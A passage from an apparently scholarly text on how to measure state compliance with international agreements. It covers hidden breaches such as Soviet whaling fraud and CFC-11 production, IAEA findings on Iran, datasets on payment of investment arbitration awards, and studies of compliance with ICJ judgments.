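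The chance of detecting a breach depends partly on who is looking. *Information & International Agreements* (Koremenos and Raustiala, 2010) borrows two terms from research on the United States Congress. A "police patrol" is a central body that searches for violations, as nuclear inspectors do. A "fire alarm" is a procedure that lets private parties report them, as when a foreign investor brings a claim against a government. States also watch each other with satellites and seismic sensors, and many treaties rely on states to report on themselves, which Koremenos and Raustiala note is often unreliable. They also discuss work by Xinyuan Dai, who found that treaties need less central monitoring when victims can easily see the breach and who caused it, as an investor can when a government seizes its factory. Central monitoring matters more for a breach such as a secret laboratory, which nobody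 notices immediately.

When two monitors work separately, the overlap between their findings gives a rough estimate of how many breaches both missed. Suppose inspectors find 20 breaches, satellites find 15, and six appear on both lists. The satellites found six of the inspectors' 20, or 30 percent. If they also found 30 percent of all breaches, there were 15/0.3 = 50. The two lists contain 29 different breaches, so neither monitor found the other 21. This method, which biologists also use to count fish, assumes that the two monitors find breaches independently, but a careless violator is easier for both to catch. That increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low.

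Deliberate breaches are usually harder to find than innocent ones, because the people responsible conceal them. If there are 50 innocent breaches, of which monitors find 90 percent, and 50 deliberate ones, of which they find 10 percent, the record will contain 45 innocent breaches and five deliberate ones. A reader will conclude that only a tenth of breaches are deliberate. This is a problem for the managerial school. Chayes and Chayes say that even a passing familiarity with foreign affairs suggests that states rarely violate treaties wilfully, but people familiar with foreign affairs mostly know about the violations that have been discovered.

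A negotiator can work out what share of breaches, *d*, monitors must detect before she can trust a record. If they found three breaches in 100 occasions, and she needs a partner who complies at least 95 percent of the time, the true total can be no more than five. The record is good enough only if *d* is at least 3/5, or 60 percent.

### Three hidden breaches

In a 1993 footnote, Chayes and Chayes gave the whaling convention as an example of compliance without effectiveness. They wrote that the parties had "complied fully" with their quotas, and that whale numbers crashed because the quotas were too high. Within about a year, the Russian biologist Alexei Yablokov had publicly disclosed that the Soviet Union had falsified its catch records for decades.

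Former Soviet biologists, some of whom had kept the real data at personal risk, helped to correct the records. Ivashchenko, Clapham and Brownell (2011), in *Soviet illegal whaling*, report that over 40 years in the Antarctic the Soviet Union declared 185,778 whales and killed at least 338,336. The undeclared kills come to 152,558, or 45 percent of the total. Adding at least 30,000 illegal kills in the North Pacific, they put the worldwide figure at roughly 180,000. Clapham and Ivashchenko (2012) break down the southern catch by species:

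| Species | Reported | Killed |
|---|---|---|
| Humpback whale | 2,710 | 48,721 |
| Southern right whale | 4 | 3,368 |
| Sperm whale | 74,834 | 116,147 |
| Fin whale | 52,931 | 44,960 |
| All species, including others | 185,778 | 338,336 |

The fleets reported about one in 18 of the humpbacks they killed. They also reported about 8,000 more fin whales than they killed, probably to disguise catches of protected species. A researcher using the official figures would have missed the breaches and had the wrong numbers for the lawful catch.

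Observers did not stop the fraud. Soviet inspectors were usually on board, but Ivashchenko and colleagues found that they mostly helped the crews meet their production targets. An international observer scheme began in 1972, but Soviet and Japanese whalers watched each other's fleets, and some illegal hunting continued. Hakai Magazine's *Industrial Whaling of the 20th Century Was Worse Than We Thought* reports that Soviet crews illegally killed at least 17 blue whales in the scheme's first year, distracting the observer for the half hour it took to strip a carcass.

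The Soviet Union also broke the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975 and has no inspectors. Its main biological weapons organisation, Biopreparat, passed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. Ken Alibek, once its deputy head, said it employed more than 30,000 people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The biologist Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme, and Alibek left for the United States in 1992. President Boris Yeltsin admitted that year that the work had continued after the Convention took effect. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) cites the case as evidence of what can happen when a treaty relies on states to report on themselves.

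This breach is hard to express as a rate. It is one violation if we count parties, but about seventeen between 1975 and 1992 if we count party-years. Anyone who learned of it in 1992 would have had to revise every compliance rate calculated since 1975.

Scientists discovered the third breach by measuring the air. The Montreal Protocol required all countries to end production of CFC-11, a gas once widely used to make insulating foam, by 2010, apart from small exemptions. CFC-11 breaks down slowly, so researchers can infer emissions from how fast the total in the atmosphere falls. If *M* is the amount in the atmosphere, *T* is the average number of years before it breaks down, and Δ*M* is the change over a year, then emissions are approximately

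*E* = Δ*M* + *M*/*T*.

For example, if the atmosphere holds 5 million tonnes of CFC-11 and a fiftieth of it breaks down each year, the total should fall by 100,000 tonnes a year. If it falls by only 40,000, then 60,000 tonnes entered the atmosphere that year. Old foam and refrigerators still leak CFC-11, so emissions alone do not prove a breach, but these leaks should gradually shrink.

In 2018 Stephen Montzka and his colleagues reported that annual emissions had instead risen by about 13,000 tonnes after 2012, or roughly a quarter, and that new production was the likely cause. The following year, Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40 to 60 percent of the rise to eastern China. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had meanwhile found Chinese foam manufacturers who said they used the gas. By 2019, global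 emissions had fallen back to around their earlier level.

Atmospheric monitoring is hard to evade because it tracks total emissions wherever they occur, but it does not by itself identify the producer or show whether a government knew. The Protocol limits a country's total production, so a secret private factory can put its government in breach even if officials are trying to close it.

The whaling fraud stayed hidden for more than four decades, the weapons programme for well over a decade, and the CFC-11 production for about six years. Routine treaty inspections exposed none of them. These cases exclude any breaches that are still secret, so they are not a random sample of hidden breaches.

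### Findings by the IAEA Board

Official findings of breach avoid some of these arguments, because somebody with authority has decided the question. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear material in states that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. These inspections and the accounting rules that go with them are called safeguards. If a state breaks its safeguards agreement, the IAEA's Board of Governors, which consists of 35 governments, can formally find it in non-compliance. Up to June 2025 the Board had done so for six states, including Iran twice:

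| Year | State | How the problem came to light |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | Iraq | Special inspections after the Gulf War |
| 1992 | Romania | A new government disclosed its predecessor's plutonium work |
| 1993 | North Korea | Inspectors' samples did not match the state's declaration |
| 2004 | Libya | The government disclosed its weapons programme and gave it up |
| 2005 | Iran | An exile group revealed secret sites in 2002 |
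| 2011 | Syria | Israel bombed a suspected reactor in 2007 |
| 2025 | Iran | Inspectors found uranium particles at undeclared sites |

The Board also made further findings about North Korea, which do not add a state to the list.

*NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the resolution that the IAEA Board adopted on 12 June, identifies the breach as Iran's repeated failure since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared nuclear material and activities. The Board declared that the agency could not verify that Iran had not diverted material to a bomb, but it did not declare that Iran was building one. The sites involved belonged to a secret programme that, according to the agency, ran until the early 2000s. The Board therefore made its finding some twenty years after much of the underlying activity, and a chart of findings by year would put that activity in the wrong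 decade.

The Board made the finding by vote, and AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025) reports that 19 members supported the resolution, three opposed it and 11 abstained. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined in. In November the Board passed another resolution asking for full inspections and information about Iran's enriched uranium. *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (Davenport, 2025) reports that Iran responded by cancelling an arrangement for resuming inspections at the bombed sites.

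By June 2026, inspectors had been unable to check Iran's declared stock of enriched uranium for about a year. The IAEA Board passed *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) by 21 votes to three, with ten abstentions, regretting that Iran had still not remedied its non-compliance. On 9 September 2026, the Board reported Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years. Arab News' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* gives the vote as 23 to three, with eight abstentions, and explains that the 2025 finding of non-compliance had not by itself sent the matter to the Council.

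The Times of Israel's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council for nuclear ‘non-compliance’* reports that Iran's ambassador called inspections "currently impossible" because of American and Israeli attacks. Iran's argument that it is unable to comply has some force for damaged sites during a war, but it cannot excuse the failures in the 2025 finding, which came before the bombing. Someone counting Iran's breaches would need to treat the two periods separately.

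It would be easy to turn these findings into a compliance rate. About 180 states have comprehensive safeguards agreements, and the Board has found six in non-compliance, so about 97 percent have a clean record. But a finding requires a state to commit a breach, somebody to detect it and the Board to vote for a resolution. If *v* is the chance that the Board makes a formal finding once it knows of a breach, then

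*F* = *dvB*.

With six findings, a detection probability of 50 percent and a 60 percent chance of a formal finding (*v*), the estimate is 20 breaches. These values are invented, but *v* is certainly less than one. In 2004, for example, South Korea disclosed that its scientists had secretly enriched a small amount of uranium. The Board expressed serious concern but made no formal finding of non-compliance.

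The 97 percent would thus measure how rarely a majority of the Board has been willing to declare a known breach. It would also group a case involving about 100 milligrams of plutonium in Romania with Iraq's attempt to build a bomb. Dunworth (2019), in *Compliance and Enforcement in WMD-Related Treaties*, adds that most parties to treaties on weapons of mass destruction have never had such weapons and may have joined for access to trade or technology. Their clean records are little evidence of how states that want a bomb behave.

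### American compliance reports

A government can publish its own judgement without waiting for a vote. American law requires the executive to report to Congress on other states' compliance with arms control agreements, and the State Department publishes a version of the report. In recent editions, the department has said that Russia and North Korea have offensive biological weapons programmes, which both governments deny. Since the Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspectors, these reports are among the few regular assessments of whether states comply with it.

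The reports draw on satellites, intercepted communications and human sources that few international bodies could match. Readers usually cannot examine that evidence, but they can check some accusations that don't depend on it. In January 2023 the State Department told Congress that Russia was not complying with New START, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons. As Wasil and colleagues recount, Russia had refused to resume inspections and had not met the United States in the treaty's joint commission since October 2021. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation, citing Western support for Ukraine. Anyone could see that the inspections had stopped, so the remaining argument was about whether Russia had a legal justification.

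An accusation about a secret laboratory is harder to assess. The Reagan administration's reports listed many alleged Soviet violations, and Chayes and Chayes considered all but Krasnoyarsk contestable. Yet one of those contestable allegations, that the Soviet Union had an offensive biological weapons programme, was true. By contrast, the American government insisted before the 2003 invasion of Iraq that Iraq had stockpiles of chemical and biological weapons, and searches afterwards found none.

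Wrong accusations change the arithmetic. If *N* states are party to a treaty, *B* of them are in breach, and an accuser wrongly accuses a share *f* of the innocent ones, the expected number of accusations is

*A* = *dB* + *f*(*N* − *B*).

With 200 parties, ten violators, a detection probability of 60 percent and a false accusation rate of 2 percent, the expected number of accusations, *A*, is 9.8. This nearly equals the number of violators, but about four of the accusations are false and the accuser misses four violators.

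The United States also judges its own conduct, and normally reports that it is in compliance. Under the ABM Treaty, the Defense Department had a special legal unit check tests for Reagan's missile defence programme against detailed internal rules. The unit concluded that the tests were lawful, often because of design limits that outsiders could not see. The rules were classified. Chayes and Chayes think that the unit applied them conscientiously, but doubt that the United States would have accepted Soviet tests on the same basis. Earlier, American crews working on missile silos had covered them with opaque shelters, although the United States had promised not to conceal such work from satellites.

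An accuser might also, for political reasons, exaggerate a doubtful case to justify leaving a treaty or overlook a clear one to protect negotiations. American reports are therefore more useful as a list of cases to investigate than as a count of breaches for calculating a rate, unless other evidence supports the charges.

### When the measuring instrument changes

The people who look for breaches change their methods and priorities, so a trend in recorded breaches can have little to do with how states behave. If the bias in detection were consistent, researchers could still compare one year with the next.

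The European Commission monitors whether European Union members follow EU law. It can open an infringement case against a government and eventually refer the case to the EU's Court of Justice. Daniel Kelemen and Tommaso Pavone found that between 2004 and 2018 the number of cases the Commission opened fell by about two-thirds, and referrals to the Court fell by nearly nine-tenths. Over the same period the EU grew from 15 members to 28, so more governments could break its rules.

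Kelemen and Pavone argue that infringement cases fell by two-thirds because the Commission's leaders chose to enforce less. The Commission also proposes EU legislation, and its leaders worried that they would lose support for their proposals if they sued governments, so they turned to private dialogue. If the number of breaches stayed the same, the chance of a breach leading to a case also fell by two-thirds, and someone who used cases to measure breaches would mistakenly conclude that compliance had improved enormously.

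The Commission could reply that dialogue fixes problems faster than a lawsuit, and some governments probably did correct breaches before a formal case began. But those breaches still happened, and the count of cases omits them. Under either explanation, the fall in cases is not evidence that governments broke fewer rules.

Human rights research has a similar problem with reporting. Scholars often score countries by reading the annual reports of the State Department and Amnesty International. Ann Marie Clark and Kathryn Sikkink warned that these reports had become longer and more detailed, which could make governments look worse. Suppose a government tortures 100 people in 1980 and 60 in 2010, but the share of cases that monitors learn of rises from 20 percent to 50 percent. The number of reported cases rises from 20 to 30, even though the real number fell.

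In 2014 Christopher Fariss tried to correct for this. His model treats a government's respect for human rights as a hidden quantity, *θ*, that researchers infer from several imperfect measures. In simplified form, a country receives a bad score when *θ* is below some threshold *α*. If monitors become stricter, *α* rises, and a government that behaves as before can receive a worse score. Earlier models assumed *α* never changed. Fariss let the thresholds change from year to year for scores based on the annual reports, and kept them fixed for records of events such as genocide and mass killing.

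Estimates with fixed thresholds showed that average respect for human rights had barely improved in decades, while estimates with changing thresholds showed that it had risen since about the 1980s. Fariss also found that ratifying the Convention against Torture was associated with better human rights practices, whereas earlier studies had often found the opposite. The association may not be causal, because states that ratify may differ from others in ways the model does not capture.

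David Cingranelli and Mikhail Filippov replied in 2018 that the improvement came from Fariss's assumptions. They replaced all the scores for lesser abuses, such as torture and political imprisonment, with random numbers. The model still produced the same upward trend, so the trend came from the records of mass killing, which is much rarer. When they relaxed the assumptions so that every measure could have a similar influence, the improvement disappeared. Fariss defended his approach in a reply.

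Researchers cannot tell from a single score whether conduct or the standard has changed, so to correct for changing standards they must assume that something else stayed constant. Fariss chose records of mass killing because historians can revise them as evidence emerges, and because a massacre is less open to interpretation than a beating in a cell. But governments might kill fewer people in massacres while torturing just as many prisoners. Cingranelli and Filippov's test with random numbers is strong evidence that the model provides little information about the trend in torture. The test does not show that reporting standards stayed the same, so researchers cannot safely use the uncorrected scores to measure that trend either.

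## Second-order compliance and how a ruling makes it countable

When a court or tribunal rules against a state, it decides what the rule means and whether the state broke it, which settles most of what researchers dispute when they count breaches. Researchers then only have to find out whether the state did what the judges ordered. This is easier than judging the state's conduct under the treaty, but it still requires several decisions that can greatly change the compliance rate.

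### What a ruling adds to a treaty rule

Egypt's 1992 investment treaty with Spain promises investors "fair and equitable treatment". The promise applies to every Spanish investor every day, and people can disagree about what is fair, so nobody could list all the occasions on which Egypt might have broken it. *Compliance politics and international investment disputes* (Strain, Lie and colleagues, 2024) describes a dispute that began when gas stopped reaching a liquefied natural gas plant in Egypt owned by an investor, Unión Fenosa Gas. The company brought a claim under the treaty, and in August 2018 a tribunal found that Egypt had broken its promise and ordered it to pay $2.01 billion.

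Rulings like this award can serve as the denominator of a compliance rate. Courts and arbitration institutions keep registers of their cases, so a researcher can count the published rulings against states over a given period. Each ruling also identifies the state that has to act, as in this case, where the treaty binds both Egypt and Spain but only Egypt owes the $2.01 billion.

The award also settles what the rule means for this dispute. Meyer points out that judges and arbitrators must decide whether a state's conduct satisfied the rule, while diplomats can leave the matter open. A researcher studying the award does not have to decide whether cutting off the gas was unfair. Egypt has a duty to pay even if she thinks the tribunal was wrong.

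The tribunal then turned a vague duty into a specific one, to pay a sum of money. Simmons says studies of second-order compliance can establish a compliance rate more convincingly partly because a precise decision narrows the range of behaviour that counts as compliance. Some rulings are less precise. The International Court of Justice told Senegal to submit Hissène Habré's case to its prosecutors "without further delay", but set no date.

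Some systems add a deadline and a body that follows up. A member that loses a case at the World Trade Organization gets a "reasonable period of time" to change its policy, and an arbitrator can set the length of that period. A committee of European governments supervises how states carry out judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, and closes each case when it is satisfied that the state has complied. A researcher can use such a committee's decisions instead of judging compliance herself, but she then adopts its standards.

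Investment awards have no such supervisor. The University of Oslo, where Strain and several of her colleagues work, says on their project page that there is no final arbiter of compliance with awards. Its *Data collection*, an appeal for information from lawyers and officials, adds that there is no public register either. The researchers have to search for evidence of each payment themselves.

A specific order can also be much narrower than the rule behind it. Investment tribunals can rarely order a state to repeal a law, and Strain and colleagues found only 19 awards with any remedy besides money. A government can therefore achieve full second-order compliance by paying an award, even if it keeps the policy that broke the treaty and so remains in first-order breach.

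### Why a government might obey a ruling but not a rule

Roger Fisher argued that a government is likely to suffer more political damage at home for defying a specific decision against it than for breaking a standing rule. Before the decision, ministers can say that the rule allows what they are doing, and most voters cannot tell whether they are right. Afterwards, ministers have to defend ignoring a court that has already rejected their argument. Opposition parties and campaign groups can quote the judgment against them.

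Simmons discusses research on international disputes which found that governments can make concessions more easily when a third party legally requires them. A minister who would look weak for giving a strip of land to a neighbouring country can tell voters that the court's ruling left her no choice.

Both arguments depend on who would benefit from compliance. A judgment that protects a country's own citizens has natural domestic supporters, but an order to pay $2 billion of public money to a foreign gas company may have very few, and a government might gain votes by refusing. Fisher's argument is therefore probably weaker for investment awards than for many human rights judgments. Even where it is strong, it is a reason not to estimate compliance with treaties from compliance with rulings.

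### The choices that remain

A researcher with a complete list of rulings still has to decide what to count as one case. Suppose a human rights court rules against states ten times, and each time orders the state to pay a victim, reopen an investigation and change a law. The states pay all ten victims, reopen five investigations and change two laws, both in cases where they also reopened the investigation. They have carried out 17 of 30 orders, or 57 percent, but only two of ten rulings in full, or 20 percent. If carrying out one order were enough to count as complying with a ruling, the rate would be 100 percent.

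As with tied aid, the compliance rate depends on whether the researcher counts cases or money. Strain and colleagues found fairly little non-payment among awards below $100 million, but awards above $1 billion were evenly split between paid and unpaid. A rate measured in dollars could therefore be much lower than one measured in awards.

Partial payment raises a similar problem. Venezuela paid the mining company Gold Reserve more than $250 million after the two sides settled, but it still owed $930 million. A researcher could record this as compliance, noncompliance or about 21 percent compliance.

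She must also decide how long to wait before recording a failure. A state has hardly had time to pay an award issued a week ago, and some states pay after many years. The Global Legal Post's *Investors using media to pressurise states into paying $83bn of unpaid arbitral debts* reports that Spain agreed in June 2025 to pay $32 million to Blasket, a US-based company, and calls this Spain's first payment of an award. Spain had faced about 50 claims over changes to its renewable energy policy.

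One solution is to measure compliance with every award over the same period. Suppose a dataset contains 100 awards. Sixty are at least five years old, and states paid 45 of those within five years. The other 40 are newer, and states have paid ten so far. The overall rate is 55 percent, but the five-year rate is 45 out of 60, or 75 percent. A large batch of new awards would lower the overall rate even if states' behavior did not change.

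A challenge to an award can also suspend its enforcement. Under the rules of the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), the World Bank body that administers many of these cases, either side can ask a new committee to annul an award, and the committee can suspend enforcement while it decides. For awards made elsewhere, a state can ask a national court to set the award aside. States or investors brought one of these challenges in 68 percent of the disputes that Strain and colleagues studied, usually without success. A researcher who counts every month of delay as a breach would include months in which nobody could enforce the award.

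If the committee annuls the whole award, the state no longer has anything to pay, so it makes sense to remove the award from both the numerator and the denominator. Counting it as non-payment would blame the state for not paying money it no longer owed, and counting it as compliance would credit the state for getting the award annulled.

Even this rule has exceptions. In December 2021 a Dutch court set aside an award to Cairn Energy against India, but only because the company had settled with India and chose not to object. Two months later the company confirmed that it had received its tax refund of $1.06 billion. Strain and colleagues sensibly recorded the award as paid.

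Some settlements reduce the debt, while others replace it with something else. Mongolia and the company Khan Resources agreed to reduce an $80 million award by $10 million, which is easy to treat as nearly full payment. Pakistan owed Karkey $845 million, but instead released the company's detained ships as part of a deal in which the two sides ended their other lawsuits. That settlement can't be expressed as a percentage of the award.

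An investor can sometimes persuade a court in another country to seize a state's property. The investor gets its money, but the state has not complied, because compliance depends on what the state does. Researchers should therefore record seizures separately from compliance.

### What happened to 236 awards

The most thorough attempt to apply such rules to investment awards is Strain and colleagues' dataset, Compliance Politics and International Investment Disputes (COPIID). Lawyers and officials had long taken payment for granted. An earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *Compliance with ISDS Awards* (Chernykh, Langford and colleagues, 2022), notes the common assumption that states generally comply with awards of damages.

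The team began with 1,271 publicly known disputes under investment treaties up to the end of 2020. Tribunals had decided 595 of them, and another 615 were pending, had been dropped or may have settled before an award. The published breakdown does not account for the remaining 61. Investors won 44 percent of the decided cases, so the state had broken a treaty in 260 of them.

In 24 of the 260, the tribunal awarded no compensation or part of the final award was still pending. For the other 236, a team of 16 coders looked for public evidence of payment up to the end of 2022. They searched court records, company statements and news reports in many languages, and recorded an award as "unknown" if they found nothing. They recorded a refusal only if they were highly certain that the state had not paid and would not pay.

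| Outcome | Awards | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Full or partial payment | 101 | 43% |
| Clear refusal to pay | 10 | 4% |
| Annulled or set aside in full | 17 | 7% |
| Unknown | 108 | 46% |

Leaving out the 17 awards that no longer required payment gives a denominator of 219. If a share *u* of the 108 unknown awards were in fact paid, the compliance rate is

*C* = (101 + 108*u*)/219.

*C* is 46 percent if states paid none of the unknown awards and 95 percent if they paid all of them. Dropping the unknown awards gives 101 out of 111, or 91 percent, which is right for the whole group only if states also paid 91 percent of the unknown awards.

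The 91 percent figure may be too high. The coders could record a payment as soon as they found evidence of one, but they needed near-certainty to record a refusal, so many refusals probably ended up among the unknown awards. But the unknown awards may also include payments, because a state that pays promptly and privately gives the investor no reason to go to court and may leave no public trace.

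Legal proceedings were pending or had only recently ended for 37 of the unknown awards. If states had paid none of these 37 by the end of 2022, the highest possible rate on that date falls from 95 to 79 percent. Some of those states may have paid since, which is another reason to report the rate with its date.

A negotiator who needs at least an 80 percent chance that a state will pay an award would have to believe that states paid about 69 percent of the awards whose outcomes are unknown. If she needs a 95 percent chance, she would have to believe they paid nearly all of them. She would also have to accept partial payment, since the 101 successes include it.

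A 2024 study by ICSID staff gives a similarly wide range of rates. The study covers only ICSID awards with no annulment or similar proceeding pending at the end of 2021, according to Freshfields' *ICSID background paper on compliance and enforcement of awards*. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, states voluntarily complied with or settled 66 percent of the 151 awards of damages. The rate rises to 90 percent when the count excludes awards for which enforcement was pending, the investor did not pursue enforcement, or the outcome was unavailable. National Law Review's *New ICSID report shows high level satisfaction ICSID awards* reports that the winner obtained satisfaction in 97 percent of known outcomes, including by successful enforcement.

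All three figures could be accurate. An investor deciding whether to bring a claim might care most about the 97 percent figure, although it leaves out winners who gave up or are still waiting. The 66 percent figure is a better starting point for measuring second-order compliance, though it includes settlements that may have changed what the state owed.

The ICSID study counted 80 awards of legal costs separately and found voluntary compliance with only 36 percent of them. Pooling these with the damages awards would lower the compliance rate from 66 to about 56 percent. But tribunals can order either side to pay costs, so the pooled figure might include investors who failed to pay states.

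Lawyers have said for years that losing parties honour 90 percent of international arbitral awards without any court's involvement, which happens to match the study's figure. Rogers, Drahozal and colleagues (2025) examine this claim in *Complying in the Shadow of the Award* and conclude that it seems to rest more on "armchair empiricism" than on rigorous testing.

### Differences between states

Payment records vary widely between states, which an average over all awards does not show. COPIID has evidence that Argentina paid 83 percent of the awards it had to pay, compared with 12 percent for Venezuela and 5 percent for Spain. These three states account for 59 of the 260 awards, so they have a large effect on the overall rate. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Spain tops the ranking as the most non compliant state* (2025) reports on a separate study in which Spain also had the worst record.

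Spain's 5 percent rate implies that the coders found evidence of payment in one case before 2023, but The Global Legal Post dates the first payment to 2025. The two sources may define payment differently. Spain's rate for that period is either 5 percent or zero, depending on that one disputed case.

A state's payment rate also depends on how open its government is, because an award with an unknown outcome counts as having no evidence of payment. Mexico publishes its payments to foreign investors on a government website, while Canada's are harder to find. Among states with more than four awards, only Mexico has a payment rate above 85 percent. Mexico may pay more reliably than most states, but its payments are also easier to find.

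Investors may still collect the money after a date when the rate is low. They had brought 172 proceedings to have awards recognised or enforced in national courts, often several for the same award. IISD's *News in Brief* reports that the UK Supreme Court has since ruled that states cannot use immunity to block the registration of ICSID awards, and that the US Supreme Court refused to hear appeals by Spain and Russia over enforcement. These decisions may help investors collect old debts, which would increase the number of paid awards without making any government more willing to comply.

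### Unión Fenosa v Egypt and disputes that end without payment

Egypt did not pay the $2.01 billion when the tribunal ordered it to. It applied to have the award annulled, and Unión Fenosa Gas asked courts in the United States, Britain, Luxembourg, the British Virgin Islands and the Netherlands to recognise or enforce it. The annulment committee ended the suspension of enforcement in January 2020, but an American court later agreed to pause the company's case.

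The two sides were also negotiating. They reached a settlement in February 2020, but it collapsed within months because the pandemic prevented them from meeting its conditions. They revived it in December and completed it in March 2021. Under its terms, the plant would restart production, some of the company's shares would change hands, and the company would be restructured. Egypt made no direct payment to Unión Fenosa Gas, and both sides dropped their legal proceedings.

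Egypt did not pay the award, but a researcher who called the case a breach would mislead readers, because the company accepted a working plant and a corporate deal in place of the money. The settlement replaced Egypt's original obligation with a new one, which Egypt carried out.

Strain and colleagues record whether a dispute was resolved separately from whether the state paid. A dispute counts as resolved if there is evidence that the state paid or the parties settled, if a committee or court annulled the award, or if the tribunal found a breach but awarded no compensation. By this measure, 61 percent of disputes were resolved, 31 percent were not, and 8 percent had appeals pending. Payments and annulments account for 50 of the 61 points. The remaining 11 points, or about 26 awards, must be mostly settlements without evidence that the state paid.

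The evidence that an award was resolved is often weak. For 35 percent of awards, the team had primary evidence, such as proof of payment or a decision annulling the award. For the other 26 percent, it relied on secondary reports, or knew of a settlement but not whether the state had paid what it promised. Belize, for example, settled with one group of investors, who still had to go to court to enforce the resulting award of $96 million.

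Resolution is a poor substitute for compliance, though it is a useful measure for a company or diplomat who wants the dispute to end. A state that persuades a committee to annul every award against it would have a resolution rate of 100 percent without paying anybody. A weaker party may also accept a bad settlement because it lacks the means to keep fighting. If a ruling ordered a state to dismantle a weapon and the state offered money instead, the dispute might be resolved while the weapon remained.

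### Whether two coders reach the same answer

Because so much depends on judgement, Strain and colleagues tested whether different people would code the same case the same way. They gave a randomly chosen tenth of the cases to new coders, who recorded six items without seeing the original answers. The two sets of answers agreed 97.2 percent of the time.

That average includes items that are easy to code, such as the amount of compensation and whether a court had set the award aside. Coders disagreed in four cases on whether the state had paid. Those cases were 13 percent of the sample, which implies a sample of about 30. In two of them, the dataset listed the outcome as unknown, but the second coder thought the evidence of non-payment was clear. The team attributes the other two disagreements to the original coder having spent more time on the case or knowing the country better.

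Two cases out of 30 matter because the dataset has only ten clear refusals. If the same proportion of all 236 awards moved from "unknown" to "refused", there would be about 16 more refusals, and the rate among known outcomes would fall from 91 to 80 percent. Two cases are far too few to estimate the real number of refusals. The bounds would change less, with the lower bound staying at 46 percent and the upper bound falling from 95 to 88 percent.

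Agreement between coders also doesn't show that the public sources are complete. If a government paid in secret, both coders would record the outcome as unknown, and so they would agree. In January 2023 the team began interviewing officials, investors and lawyers to fill some of these gaps, but it kept their answers out of the public data. It also planned a second release with information up to the end of 2024, so that states would have had at least four years, instead of two, to pay each award in the dataset.

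## What the records of international courts and tribunals show

Researchers who study compliance with rulings of the International Court of Justice (ICJ) have little more to work with than those who track investment awards, for which there is no public register of payments. The Court publishes detailed records of its cases up to the judgment, but Judge Robert Jennings complained in the 1990s that it was hard to find out what happened afterwards. Most figures on compliance with ICJ rulings therefore come from individual scholars, who read news reports and diplomatic letters and decide for themselves whether each state did what the Court ordered. Researchers can work from official files when they study the European and Inter-American human rights courts, whose judgments are followed up by official bodies, or the World Trade Organization (WTO), which has a procedure for disputes about compliance.

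### Final judgments of the ICJ

Constanze Schulte's 2004 book on compliance with the Court's decisions covers nearly sixty years of cases. Garay, Hathaway and Zhang (2025), in *The World Court’s Enforcement Dilemma*, quote her conclusion that the record for judgments is positive overall. She found that states had openly and wilfully disregarded only four:

- *Corfu Channel* (1949), in which Albania owed Britain compensation for damage to its warships;
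- *Fisheries Jurisdiction* (1974), in which Iceland had excluded foreign fishing boats from waters near its coast;
- *Tehran Hostages* (1980), in which Iran held American embassy staff;
- *Nicaragua* (1986), in which the United States had supported an armed rebellion.

Even in these cases, Schulte thought later events had reduced the effects. Some losing states complied partly or eventually, and in other cases the law or the politics changed so much that the original judgment mattered less. Her conclusion covers the record as a whole and does not include a compliance rate.

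Paulson (2004), in *Compliance With Final Judgments of the International Court of Justice Since 1987*, defined compliance as accepting the judgment as final and performing any binding obligation reasonably and in good faith. According to Garay and colleagues, he found full compliance with 80 percent of decisions from 1946 to 1987 and 60 percent from 1987 to 2004.

The second figure comes from very few cases. Paulson listed 14 judgments but left *Avena* out of his analysis because the Court had only just decided it. Webb's *Patience and Perseverance* names the five others that earlier studies found to have met with "less compliance". That leaves eight of 13 judgments with better compliance, or 62 percent, which fits the published figure. Even if the true rate had stayed at 80 percent, 13 judgments would include eight or fewer cases of compliance about one time in ten, so the apparent decline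 could be chance.

The decline could also reflect when Paulson checked. By 2004, states had had at least 17 years to carry out the judgments in his first period, but Nigeria had had less than two years to carry out the October 2002 judgment that gave the Bakassi Peninsula to Cameroon. Paulson noted that states that complied fully took more than two and a half years on average. Webb reports that Nigeria and Cameroon agreed on a comprehensive settlement in 2006, and that El Salvador and Honduras finished marking out their border that year, 14 years after the Court had drawn it. If both now count as successes, the rate for the later period rises to ten of 13, or 77 percent, and the decline almost disappears.

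One of Paulson's coding rules probably raised his compliance rates. Where he found little information and no public complaint, he assumed that the state had complied. That is reasonable for a border dispute, since a government that has won territory will usually protest if it does not get it. It is less safe when the winning state has decided that complaining is not worth the trouble. The study of investment awards recorded such cases as "unknown", and nearly half of its awards were in that category.

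### Why two datasets disagree about the same judgments

*Compliance with ICJ/PCIJ Decisions on Territorial, River, and Maritime Issues* (Mitchell and Hensel 2007) reports a much higher compliance rate. It covers every award on a territorial, river or maritime claim by the ICJ or its predecessor, the Permanent Court of International Justice, up to May 2007. Mitchell and Hensel used news archives, diplomatic histories and reference works on boundaries to check whether both sides had accepted each decision and carried it out. Both sides did so in 25 of 29 cases, and in another three they did so after going back to court. In the remaining case, about a dam project that Hungary had abandoned and Slovakia had continued, they still had not done so. The compliance rate is therefore 86 percent, or 97 percent if the three delayed cases are counted.

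Nine of the judgments in this dataset are also in Paulson's. Mitchell and Hensel count eight of the nine (89 percent) as successes, while the list Webb gives shows full compliance with only five (56 percent).

The dispute between Libya and Chad shows how this can happen. In February 1994 the Court awarded Chad the whole of the Aouzou Strip, a desert border region over which the two countries had fought a war. Libya rejected the ruling at first and reportedly sent more troops, but then negotiated, and it had withdrawn its forces by the end of May. Mitchell and Hensel, who were looking for the end of the territorial claim, record compliance. Paulson was looking for performance in good faith over several years. He cites later complaints from Chad and a Libyan book celebrating thirty years of the revolution, in which all seven maps still placed the strip inside Libya. Webb mentions reports that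 Libyan nationals and rebels supported by Libya had remained in the strip.

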